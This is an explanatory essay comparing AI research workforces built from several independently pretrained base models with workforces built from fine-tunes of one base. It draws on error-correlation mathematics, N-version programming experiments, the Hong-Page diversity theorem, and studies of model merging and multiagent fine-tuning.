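# Diversity in AI Research Workforces: Several Base Models or Fine-Tunes of One

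## AI research workforces and the ways their members can differ

An AI research workforce is a group of AI systems that develop further AI systems. Its members write training code, launch and monitor experiments, analyse the results and, increasingly, suggest what to try next. Each member is a running instance of a large language model (a neural network that produces text and code), equipped with tools such as a command line and able to work for hours on one assignment. Drawing on an expert workshop held in July 2025, Toner, Beers and colleagues (2026) report in *When AI Builds AI* that the companies building the most capable models already use their own best models, often before public release, to build better ones.

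Suppose that a laboratory has the computing power to run 10,000 such AI researchers at once. It could train one strong model and run it 10,000 times, with specialised versions for particular jobs. Human employers don't have this option, because they can't hire copies of one person. Or the laboratory could train several models separately from scratch and divide the 10,000 places among them. The two workforces would be the same size but would differ in how much their members have in common.

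The number is realistic. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. Each of these agents counts for less than a full-time researcher, because an Anthropic study covered in Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* found that agents spend around 80 per cent of their session time waiting for human input. Full automation would remove that wait. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues that soon after full automation, developers could run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers today.

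### How much of the research AI already does

Anthropic rates its own research and development work on a six-step scale, from no AI involvement to AI operating with no human in the loop. By its count, Claude "led" 26 per cent of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. To lead, on this scale, is to complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. No area that the company measured had reached full autonomy. The raw material for the ratings was internal: Slack messages and other work records, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*

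OpenAI measures the share of research tasks that agents finish without help. Its *Research acceleration* (2026), an update of 18 November, estimates that in October agents succeeded at 46 per cent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's caution that some of the rise may only reflect a change in which tasks researchers choose to hand over.

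All of these figures are self-reported. The closest thing to an outside check is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* recounts. But the scores came from Anthropic's own index, and METR discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence its evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace how METR reached its conclusion.

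### From one base model to many researchers

Making a language model begins with pretraining, the long and expensive part. The network starts with random values for its weights, the billions of adjustable numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. It receives a passage of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The training procedure then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Repeating this many times over a very large body of text and other data produces a base model, or "base" for short. A base contains a lot of information about the world and about code, but it only continues the prompts it is given.

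Fine-tuning trains a base model further to make it useful, at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies examples of good work, such as a bug report paired with the correct repair, and trains the model to reproduce them. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts, a grader scores them, and training makes whatever led to high scores more likely. Forethought's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which developers use to turn a system that imitates internet text into a helpful assistant.

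A developer can fine-tune a model without changing its original weights, by freezing them and training a small set of additional numbers, called an adapter, that modifies their effect. In low-rank adaptation, a common version of this method, the adapter for each large table of weights is the product of two thin tables. A table of 4,096 by 4,096 entries holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 for that table has 131,072, or 0.8 per cent as many. A laboratory could keep one base model in memory and attach a debugging adapter for one job and a data-cleaning adapter for another.

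A model produced by any of these procedures is a fine-tune, and different fine-tunes of the same base are siblings. Copies are more alike than siblings. They are running instances with identical weights that differ only in prompt, memory, tools and random sampling. Most of the 30,000 agents on a platform like Anthropic's would presumably be copies of a few models.

### A scale of differences

Two AI researchers share less the earlier they diverge in this history. The table is ordered from the latest point of divergence to the earliest.

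| Where the difference enters | What varies | What the members still share |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Random draws during writing | Weights, instructions, memory |
| Prompt, memory and tools | Assigned role, documents read, notes from earlier work | All weights |
| Fine-tuning | Weights or adapters from late training | The base model |
| Fork partway through pretraining | Data and settings after the fork | Early pretraining, usually the architecture |
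| Separate pretraining | Starting weights, and possibly data, architecture and training method | Whatever sources and methods the developers reuse |

Random sampling can make copies of the same model behave differently. The model outputs probabilities for the next word, and the surrounding software uses them to pick each word at random, so two copies with the same prompt soon write different sentences and may settle on different plans. Differences in memory add to this. A copy that has spent a week on a failing training run has notes that another copy lacks, although both would read those notes in the same way.

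Developers save snapshots of the weights during pretraining, and they can create a fork by continuing from one snapshot along two paths, say one heavy in mathematics and the other in biology. If the fork comes after 2 per cent of the training, the two bases are close to being separate models, but if it comes after 95 per cent, they look more like fine-tunes of one model that had unusually long fine-tuning.

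Single-base and multi-base workforces occupy different parts of one scale, with forks between them. A single-base workforce consists of AI researchers that are all copies or fine-tunes of one base model, even if their prompts and specialisms vary. A multi-base workforce draws its members from two or more independently pretrained bases. It still relies on copying, since a laboratory that divides 10,000 places evenly among three bases has more than 3,000 researchers on each. Independently pretrained bases can also differ a little or a lot. Two training runs with the same data and architecture count as two bases even if they differ only in their random starting weights, and so do two models that rival teams built from different data with different methods. The number of bases therefore does not measure how differently the resulting researchers behave.

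### Skills, ideas and errors

"Diversity" can mean that the researchers have different strengths, propose different ideas, or make mistakes in different places. A workforce can have a lot of one kind of diversity and hardly any of another.

Differences in skill help a workforce divide labour. Current agents are very uneven. In OpenAI's breakdown, they succeeded unaided at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, 35 per cent that involved launching one, and 25 per cent that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. Even a specialist that was only decent at that last kind of task would be useful. Skill is also the easiest kind of difference to produce and test for. Forethought cites an analysis in which single improvements made after pretraining, such as better fine-tuning or prompting, often raised performance within a particular domain as much as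 a fivefold increase in training compute. Yet two specialists fine-tuned from the same base model may both inherit its mistaken belief about why large training runs become unstable.

Different ideas matter for search, the part of research where nobody knows which direction will work. Toner and colleagues draw on a small interview study that sorted research work into creating hypotheses, designing experiments, running them, analysing results, communicating, and studying other people's work. Variety of ideas matters most in creating hypotheses and designing experiments, which are also the tasks where people still contribute most. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released that November, some of them described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding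 agent. As long as people supply most of the ideas, they also supply much of the variety, so a workforce of identical AI copies loses little by being uniform, but it loses more as AI's share of the ideas grows.

Differences in the errors that members make matter for reviewing and for any decision based on pooled judgement, such as which of forty proposed experiments should get computing power. Language models already act as judges at massive scale, filtering training data, supporting safety training and grading solutions to problems, according to Toner and colleagues. Review is needed because apparently completed assignments can contain mistakes that take substantial human correction, as TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* notes.

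Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that, as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged, and that an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, such a review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's public site. But Anthropic presents those bugs as mistakes that its human engineers had missed. The test is therefore weak evidence of how often a Claude reviewer catches mistakes in code that Claude wrote, because the reviewer may share the flaw that caused them.

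### Error correlation and the effective number

Error correlation is how much more often two models err together, or in the same direction, than they would if their errors were independent. If two reviewers each miss 10 per cent of defects and their misses are independent, both miss the same defect 1 per cent of the time. More generally, if each reviewer has a miss rate of p and their misses have a correlation of ρ, the chance that a defect gets past both is p² + ρp(1 − p). A ρ of 0 means independence, and a ρ of 1 means that they always miss the same defects. With a 10 per cent miss rate, the chance is 5.5 per cent at ρ = 0.5 and 8.2 per cent at ρ = 0.8. At ρ = 0.8, the second reviewer stops only 18 per cent of the defects that the first misses, compared with 90 per cent if their misses were independent.

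The same thing happens when judges estimate a quantity and the laboratory averages their answers. Let n judges each predict how much a proposed change would improve the next model. Each prediction misses the truth by an error with mean zero and variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation ρ. The variance of their average is

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

whereas the average of m fully independent judges has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the effective number, the number of fully independent researchers whose averaged judgement would be as accurate as that of the actual, correlated group:

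effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The formula gives n when ρ = 0 and 1 when ρ = 1. A thousand judges are worth about 2 independent ones at ρ = 0.5 (1,000 / 500.5) and about 1.25 at ρ = 0.8. Hiring more judges does not help much, because the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ. At ρ = 0.5, ten judges are already worth 1.8, and all 10,000 of the laboratory's researchers would be worth just under 2. Lowering the correlation helps far more, since a thousand judges at ρ = 0.1 are worth almost 10.

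This is because each judge's error has a part common to the whole group, with variance ρσ², and an individual part. Averaging cancels out the individual parts but does not reduce the common part. For copies of one model, the common part would include errors that come from the shared weights, and the individual part would include errors that come from sampling or from a particular prompt.

The formula assumes that all judges are equally accurate and that the correlation is the same between every pair. These assumptions fit a group of copies fairly well but a mixed team poorly, because two copies are likely to make the same error more often than two models from different bases. The formula also leaves out constant bias. If every judge overrates every proposal by the same amount, ρ does not reflect that error and averaging does not remove it.

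Above all, it covers averaged estimates, not open-ended search. A search succeeds if one researcher finds a good idea and an experiment confirms it, even if many others propose useless ones. If a copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a given idea on each fresh attempt, 1,000 attempts have about a 63 per cent chance of finding it, and 10,000 attempts almost certainly will. This holds even if the copies would make highly correlated errors as judges. But if the chance per attempt is 1 in 10 million, 10,000 attempts have only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding the idea. Adding copies then improves the odds slowly, and adding a second base model works better only if that model is more likely to produce the idea.

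## The case for several independently trained base models

A laboratory could run a million AI researchers, each as good as the best human in the field, and still miss ideas that a smaller but more varied group would find. If they all reason the same way from the same beliefs, they will tend to try the same approaches first and give up on the same ones. The case for several base models starts from this worry, which even people who expect automation to speed up research enormously take seriously.

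Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worries that AIs might match any individual human researcher and still do worse than a group of humans, because they have less cognitive diversity and so don't find the best ideas. His essay *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (2025) compares imaginary AI companies to estimate how much faster research would go after full automation. The automated company has 200,000 AI researchers, each at the level of the world's hundred best and 50 times as fast as a person. Greenblatt guesses that its algorithms would improve about 20 times as fast as those of a company with 4,000 human researchers and the same computing power. This estimate assumes that the automated company has overcome the lack of diversity, at least far enough that it makes no big difference, but the essay does not describe how.

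A commenter objected that 1,000 AI research groups working in parallel might produce "the same 20 insights 50 times", and thought a tenfold speed-up was more likely. Greenblatt agreed that parallel work might carry a heavy penalty. Economists often model this penalty by raising the number of workers to a power below 1. At a power of 0.4, about the harshest he had heard of, having 50 times as many workers has about the same effect as making the workers 5 times as fast, and the AIs he describes would also be 50 times as fast and more capable. But he believes the 0.4 comes from studies of software engineering, where the workers are people who differ from one another. The penalty may well be harsher for AI researchers that share all their weights.

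Another commenter asked how such a company would notice that it was limited by ideas its AIs never think of. Greenblatt replied that human organisations have the same problem, and that AIs may handle it better because they coordinate well and can run experiments on their own research methods. He conceded that the first fully automated researchers might be less flexible than people and make up for it with speed and knowledge.

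### Copies or colleagues

*Rebooting the singularity*, a paper by Tom Davidson of Forethought and a co-author, assumes by default that the number of AI researchers grows in proportion to effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that two AI systems running in parallel are not like two hires, because each human researcher brings new ideas, training and background, while each AI is an "identical clone".

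Davidson's co-author gave two answers. The first was that duplicates work on many tasks in parallel, so nobody relies on them to get a single answer right. The second was a thought experiment in which a top laboratory can either duplicate Ava, a talented researcher there, n times or hire n more engineers. The duplicates arrive with no new ideas or training, but they can retrain and come up with new ideas, as engineers already do. The hires come from a limited pool of talent, so the more the laboratory hires, the further they fall below Ava's level.

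The commenter granted that a few Avas would raise output roughly in proportion to their number, but argued that a large company staffed only by Avas would be a "groupthink factory", with all of her blind spots built into everything it did. The commenter thought that scientific progress usually comes from collaboration and fierce disagreement, and that five instances of ChatGPT don't produce research ideas five times as good.

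The answer about parallel tasks works for tasks that somebody has already listed, but it is weaker when the problem is deciding what to list. The Ava argument depends on the pool of talent running out, which doesn't happen to a laboratory with a second base model. If the second base model is weaker, quality drops once, and the laboratory can then run as many researchers at that level as it can afford.

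The same worry applies to checking. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when agents built on the same model share a flaw, their agreement on a wrong result looks like corroboration. Suppose that half of all results are sound, and that a reviewer approves 90 per cent of the sound ones and 10 per cent of the unsound ones. After one approval, the odds that a result is sound are 9 to 1. A second approval raises them to 81 to 1 if the reviewers' mistakes are independent, but leaves them at 9 to 1 if the second reviewer always agrees with the first. Gradient Institute recommends varying the underlying models, training approaches and prompts, and accepts that this may make individual agents less consistent or efficient.

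### N-version programming

Software engineers tried this remedy long before language models. In N-version programming, which dates from 1978, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other. The versions run side by side, and a voter passes on the majority's output, so a mistake in only one version doesn't affect the result.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes real equipment that used multi-version programming. The slat and flap controls of the Airbus A310 ran two separately written programs and disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Around Gothenburg, the Swedish State Railways turned signals red whenever two programs disagreed. Some advocates argued that voting among the versions would allow each one to be less reliable, and one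 suggested buying versions by mail order from hobbyists.

All of this assumed that separately written programs fail independently, and Knight and Leveson tested that assumption. They gave students the specification of a simple anti-missile program, which decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project and wrote 27 versions, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from every version. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on one million random inputs and counted a failure whenever any of a version's 241 outputs differed from those of a reference program.

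Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two of the 1,255, eight programs failed at once.

Versions from both universities shared the same faults. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points lie on a straight line when they form an angle of 180 degrees, just as they do when the angle is zero. Knight and Leveson attributed the faults to gaps in the programmers' understanding of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification.

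Knight and Leveson had tested one small program, written mostly by people with little professional experience, so they drew a limited conclusion. They wrote that N-version systems may be less reliable than the independence formula predicts, not that the method does not work. Some of its proponents attacked the experiment anyway, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that critics had misdescribed their work.

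For a laboratory, though, the alternative to separate development is copying, and the 1986 data look much better by that comparison. The average version failed on about 702 of the million inputs, and an exact copy would have failed on the same ones. By the published counts, two versions picked at random from the 27 failed together on an average of only about 13 inputs, compared with about 0.4 if their failures had been independent. Separate development therefore removed about 98 per cent of the failures that two copies would share, but left some 35 times as many as independence would. One very bad version accounts for half of the 702, so the percentage is only a rough estimate.

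### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained how teams that never communicate can still make failures coincide. Let θ(x) be the chance that a version written by a randomly chosen team fails on problem x. Two teams chosen independently both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all the problems that come up in use gives the overall rate of joint failure. Since the average of a square equals the square of the average plus the variance,

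P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (mean θ)² + Var θ

Independent failures would give only (mean θ)². The extra term, Var θ, measures how much the problems differ in difficulty and is zero only if they are all equally hard. Otherwise, failures cluster on the harder problems, even if the teams have no contact.

The extra term can greatly increase the number of versions a voting system needs. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, versions fail on average on 2 inputs in 10,000. The system needs 17 such versions to bring its failure rate below one in a billion, whereas 5 would be enough if they failed independently. On inputs where θ(x) is above one half, most teams make the mistake, so adding voters makes the wrong answer more likely to win.

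Littlewood and Miller (1989) extended the model to versions made by different methods. They treated a method as a sequence of decisions and showed that different decisions are likely to lead to different behaviour. If method A fails on problem x with probability θ_A(x) and method B with probability θ_B(x), both fail with probability θ_A(x)θ_B(x). Averaging over problems gives

P(both fail) = p_A p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

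where p_A and p_B are the two methods' average failure rates. A variance cannot be negative, but a covariance can, if the problems that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Deliberate differences in method can then, in theory, do better than independence, as Littlewood noted in *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures*.

Suppose that θ, the probability that a version fails on a given problem, is 0.4 on half of all problems and 0 on the rest, so that the average version fails 20 per cent of the time. Two versions made by the same method will then both fail 8 per cent of the time, which is the sum of the squared mean of θ (4 per cent) and its variance (4 per cent). If versions made by a second method can fail only on the other half of the problems, a pair with one version from each method will never fail on the same problem.

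| How the pair came about | Chance that both fail |
|---|---|
| Exact copies that always fail on the same problems | 20% |
| Same method, separate development | 8% |
| Different methods, hard halves unrelated | 4% |
| Different methods, hard halves opposite | 0% |

For base models, the method is the training recipe (data, architecture and training procedure), and a version is the result of one training run. Because of random sampling, the rate for two copies of the same version would be between 8 and 20 per cent in this example. Training a second base with the same recipe and new starting weights brings the rate to 8 per cent. Lowering it further requires a different recipe, so the model supports using different recipes much more strongly than rerunning the same one.

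A different recipe can also increase the share of problems on which both models fail. If method B fails 60 per cent of the time on the same half that is hard for A, both members of a mixed pair fail on 12 per cent of problems, compared with 8 per cent for two versions from A. Differences can also shrink after development. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* describes a trade-off in which debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. A laboratory that trained two base models against the same tests until both passed would face much the same trade-off.

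How the laboratory combines the answers matters too. Littlewood and Miller found an optimal way to spread diversity across versions for certain systems that succeed if any one version succeeds. They found no comparably simple rule for systems that need two of three versions to be right. Open-ended search is close to the any-one-version case, while pooled judgement is closer to the two-out-of-three case.

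### Language models as the separate teams

Language models have made it easy to write many versions of a program. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the 1986 experiment with coding agents in place of students. They generated 69 programs from the original specification, each with a different combination of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 passed the acceptance test. In a million inputs, at least two versions failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many agents had made the same geometric mistake. To check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them.

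Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for a single version to 131 for a group of three. The worst case improved much more: the worst single version failed on 10,469 inputs, and the worst group of three failed on 419. This suggests that voting mostly guarded against the rare very bad program and left common mistakes in place.

In a broader test, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions to 224 programming-contest problems. They compared the improvement from majority voting with the improvement expected if the programs failed independently. Groups of five programs from different models achieved 44 per cent of the expected improvement, and groups from the same model achieved 24 per cent. Varying the prompt or the programming language made much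 less difference than varying the model. This supports the case for several base models, but the same-model groups were right more often (94 per cent against 91). A group of strong programs can beat a mixed group even if voting adds little to its accuracy. Most of the twelve models were small or old by 2026 standards, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3 Haiku.

### Hong and Page's theorem

N-version programming deals with errors. For ideas, advocates of diversity often cite a theorem from Lu Hong and Scott Page's 2004 paper, *Groups of Diverse Problem Solvers Can Outperform Groups of High-Ability Problem Solvers*. In their model, a problem is a set of possible solutions, each with a value. A solver is a fixed rule that takes any solution and either improves it or leaves it alone. Group members take turns, each starting from the solution where the last one got stuck, until none of them can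 improve it.

The theorem has three main premises. Every solver gets stuck somewhere short of the best solution. For every solution short of the best, some solver in the population can improve it. And one solver has the highest average score when working alone. If these premises hold and the pool of candidates is large enough, a sufficiently large group drawn from it at random will do better than an equally large group of its top performers.

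An example with two solvers shows how this works. Four possible solutions have values of 1, 2, 3 and 4. Solver P can get from 1 or 2 to 4 but is stuck at 3. Solver Q can get from 3 to 4 but is stuck at 1 and 2. If each solver starts from every solution equally often, P averages 3.75 and Q averages 2.75. Two copies of P still average 3.75, because both are stuck at 3, while P and Q together always reach 4.

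The proof works the same way. In a very large pool, the best type of solver appears many times, so the group of top performers consists entirely of copies of that type and gets stuck wherever it does. A large enough random group almost certainly contains every type, so it always has a member that can continue. Hong and Page also simulated many types of solver on a ring of 2,000 solutions with random values. Ten random solvers beat the ten best by about two points on a scale of 100.

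In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson attacked both results. She pointed out that the theorem as printed needed an extra condition to rule out ties in value, and that the corrected version was close to trivial. If the premises guarantee that for every sticking point somebody can get past it, a group that contains everybody will obviously beat many clones of one person. She attributed the simulation's result to randomness in how the groups were formed, and objected to using such mathematics to support claims about real institutions.

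Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that diversity does explain the simulation's result, if one measures it by how many different moves the group's members have between them. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues, in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), found that the result depends on the kind of problem. When values are random, being the best on one problem is little evidence of skill on the next. On smoother problems, where similar solutions have similar values, skill carries over and the group of top performers can win. Much of AI research is probably smooth in this sense, since a researcher who is good at making one training run efficient is usually good at the next.

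### Which premises an AI workforce meets

Thompson's point about clones is a serious objection when the subject is committees of people, because nobody can fill a committee with copies of its best member. It is much weaker here, because a single-base workforce is made up of copies, or near-copies, of the top performer. It is also easy to grant two of the premises, that every current model gets stuck on some research problems and that a laboratory can usually say which of its models is best overall.

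Other parts of Hong and Page's model fit AI research less well. Their solvers always make the same move from the same solution, whereas one copy of a language model may, through sampling or its notes, get past a point where another copy stopped. Their solvers can also tell whether a change is an improvement without running experiments, which AI researchers can't do. A commenter on Greenblatt's essay observed that ideas that look promising on small budgets often fail at larger scale. A varied workforce that is short of computing power may therefore produce good ideas but be unable to tell which ones to pass on.

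The hardest premise to meet is that some solver can improve every imperfect solution. A population of thousands of different solvers might come close, but a laboratory would have perhaps two or three base models, probably trained on much of the same text. A second base adds nothing on problems where both get stuck. A laboratory with two bases could test for this by giving each the research problems on which the other had stalled. To show a benefit, the new base would have to get further than a fresh copy of the stalled model with the same computing power.

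## The case for specialising one base model

Copying a stalled model costs a laboratory almost nothing, whereas a second base model needs its own pretraining run. People who favour a single base argue that the laboratory should spend that money on strengthening the first. Fine-tuning and varied assignments can then provide much of the diversity among researchers for far less money.

### One large training run

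The argument for concentration rests on scaling laws, which are measured relationships between a model's size, its training data, the computing power used to train it and how well it predicts text. According to this argument, the best known way to get capability from a given budget is to train one big model in the proportions derived from these laws. Splitting the same budget across millions of far smaller models with slightly different designs would yield much less. Small models are still useful for experiments. OpenAI, for instance, used them to tune the training process for GPT-4 before committing to a single large run.

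This comparison comes from a debate about whether human evolution is a good guide to AI progress, which is why the alternative is millions of tiny runs. No laboratory is considering that for its research workforce. With two bases instead of one, each would get half of the computing power rather than a millionth. Both would still be weaker than a single base trained with all of it, and so every specialist would start from a lower level. How much weaker depends on how steeply capability still rises with computing power.

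### Adding fine-tunes together

AI researchers that share a base model can also share what they learn by copying weights, which people can't do. If further training makes one copy better at debugging, the laboratory can load its new weights into all the others. This gets harder once one copy specialises in debugging and another in data cleaning, because replacing one set of weights with the other would lose a skill. Model merging is meant to keep both skills by doing arithmetic on the weights.

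*Rethinking Expert Training for Model Merging with Prompt Learning* (2026) sets out the basic method. Let W₀ stand for the weights of the base and Wᵢ for the weights of specialist i. Subtracting the first from the second gives the specialist's task vector, a record of everything that fine-tuning changed:

ΔWᵢ = Wᵢ − W₀

The developer then adds the task vectors of all the specialists to the base, multiplied by a number λ that sets how strongly they apply:

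merged weights = W₀ + λ × (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂ + … )

Here is the calculation for an imaginary model with only three weights, with λ set to 1.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Debugging specialist | 2.4 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Data-cleaning specialist | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Debugging task vector | +0.4 | 0 | +0.3 |
| Data-cleaning task vector | 0 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| Merged model | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |

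The merged model keeps the debugging specialist's change to the first weight and the data-cleaning specialist's change to the second. The two changes to the third weight cancel, returning it to its base value, so if either skill depended on that weight, the merged model loses part of that skill. This conflict between changes is called interference. Setting λ to one half gives the plain average of the two specialists (2.2, 0.9 and 0.5), which halves each change but doesn't remove the conflict. In a real network, even changes to different weights can interfere, because the output depends on all the weights together.

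Merging works because fine-tunes of the same base stay close to it, so a blend of two usually still functions. Two independently pretrained bases have no common starting point to subtract, and a weight in one has no particular relation to the weight in the same position in the other. A laboratory with three bases could therefore merge specialists within each base but could not use this method to transfer a skill from one base to another.

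A mixed workforce could still pass skills on as text. In distillation, the specialists write solutions to problems in their own fields, and the laboratory fine-tunes one model on all of them. This takes more compute than adding up weights, because the specialists have to produce the examples and the receiving model has to train on them, but the models don't need to be related. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025) used text this way to prepare the experiments in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, training specialists from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, another company's model. A single base therefore makes sharing faster and reduces the compute it needs, but sharing doesn't require one.

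### The dispute over combining

People disagree about how far fine-tunes can be combined. In one online discussion, a participant claimed that AIs derived from the same model would collaborate better than people do, partly because any fine-tune could be applied to all of them. A sceptic replied that this is true only if fine-tunes are composable, and that they didn't seem to be.

A defender of the claim answered that ordinary training routinely combines fine-tunes. When a developer trains a model on thousands of processors, each processor works out an update from its own batch of data, and the system combines the updates. Training succeeds even though some processors work from slightly outdated weights. On this view, the only open question is how much efficiency a laboratory loses by letting its copies diverge. The defender imagined a fleet of copies that do their ordinary work and send any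 new or difficult examples to a central group of a few thousand processors. This group trains on the examples continuously and sends back updated weights, so that hardly any copy is more than a few hours out of date.

The sceptic was thinking of data that differ more than batches drawn from the same mixture, such as a genome database and a collection of computer code. The sceptic expected a model trained only on the genomes to predict DNA sequences better than an equally large model trained on both, because the second would learn a vast number of small patterns in the code before it learned rare but important patterns in the genomes. Once a laboratory has specialists like these, their weights differ, so an update for one won't fit the other. The defender doubted that the narrow model would predict better, and added that specialists could still share updates within their own families.

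Recent merging experiments give each side something. Wang and colleagues made nine specialists from each of seven base models, the largest with 72 billion parameters (another word for weights). Five of the specialists covered branches of mathematics, three covered sciences and one covered code. From these the researchers built 10,866 merged models and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts unseen text. The merged models came close to a model trained on all the subjects together, and the merging itself took almost no computing time. If k is the number of specialists in the merge, the average loss follows

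loss(k) = L∞ + A / (k + b)

where L∞ is the loss that merging approaches as k grows, A sets how much there is to gain, and b is a small correction. If b is zero, going from one specialist to five captures 80 per cent of the possible gain, and going from five to nine adds only another 9 points. In the experiments too, the curve flattened after about five or six specialists. Larger bases had a lower loss for any number of specialists and needed fewer of them to get near the limit, which also supports putting the budget into one strong base.

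Merging helps for the same reason that averaging independent judges does. The Wang merges weight every specialist equally, with the weights adding up to a fixed total, so averaging shrinks the differences between task vectors and keeps what they have in common. But a skill that only one of nine specialists has learned is one of those differences, and it typically enters the merged model at a ninth of its original strength. The curve also starts from a single specialist tested on all nine subjects, including the eight it did not train for. It therefore measures how merging broadens a model, not whether the merged model is as good at algebra as the algebra specialist was. A lower loss on text also doesn't guarantee a higher success rate on tasks.

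Long specialisation makes merging harder. *From Memorization to Parameter Interference* (2025) reports that specialist image models averaged 90.0 per cent accuracy after 2,048 steps of fine-tuning and 88.4 per cent after 256. Yet under three common merging methods, the models merged from the 256-step specialists were about 3 points more accurate than those merged from the 2,048-step specialists. In language models, the extra training raised specialist accuracy from 78.2 to 81.9 per cent but lowered the accuracy of the merged models by at least 2.4 points.

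Merged models can get much worse as their specialists train for longer. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026), a simple average of specialists with 4 billion parameters scored 64.8 per cent in mathematics when each had trained for a quarter of a reference period, but 20.3 per cent when each had trained for five times the reference period. Merged models with 0.8 billion parameters had lost nearly all of their mathematical ability by three times the reference period. Larger models declined more slowly. Methods that drop part of each task vector before adding it also coped with longer training as models grew, so merging might work better with a laboratory's full-sized base model than with these small ones.

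The defender seems to be right about frequent, small updates to a shared set of weights, and the sceptic about specialists that have trained alone for a long time. A laboratory that wants variety therefore has an awkward choice. Merging often gives every specialist what the others have learned, but after each merge the workforce consists of copies again. The specialists stay different if they develop separately, but the laboratory may then have to pass their discoveries on as text, as it would with several base models.

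### Training siblings for different roles

A laboratory that wants its fine-tunes of one base model to stay different can train them to do different parts of a job. Subramaniam, Du and colleagues did this for mathematical problems in *Multiagent Finetuning* (2025). They copied one model several times and made some copies generators, which write first answers, and others critics, which read a summary of the other agents' answers and write improved ones. After two rounds, a majority vote decided the final answer.

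The vote also replaced an answer key in training. Each generator trained only on its own first answers that agreed with the vote. Each critic trained on its own records of cases where a wrong first answer ended up right and cases where the answer was right throughout, with "right" again meaning that it agreed with the vote. The copies were identical at the start, so their first differences could come only from random sampling. Training each copy on its own output then built on those differences, whereas training one model on all the copies' output would have averaged them out.

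The table gives the percentage of correct answers on competition problems from the three easiest of five difficulty levels, after one round of training on 500 examples.

| Model | Untrained, alone | Untrained copies, debating | Copies of one fine-tune, debating | Separately trained roles, debating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 60.6 |
| Phi-3 | 45.6 | 53.4 | 56.8 | 58.8 |
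| Mistral | 16.6 | 18.2 | 19.2 | 22.5 |
| LLaMA-3 | 46.8 | 51.6 | 52.4 | 57.4 |

Separate training adds between 2 and 5 points, as the last two columns show. Most of these scores have a standard error of about 2 points, so none of the four gaps is convincing alone, but all four favour separate training, as do the gaps on an easier set of word problems. For GPT-3.5 and Phi-3, more than half of the total improvement came from debate between copies that had not been fine-tuned.

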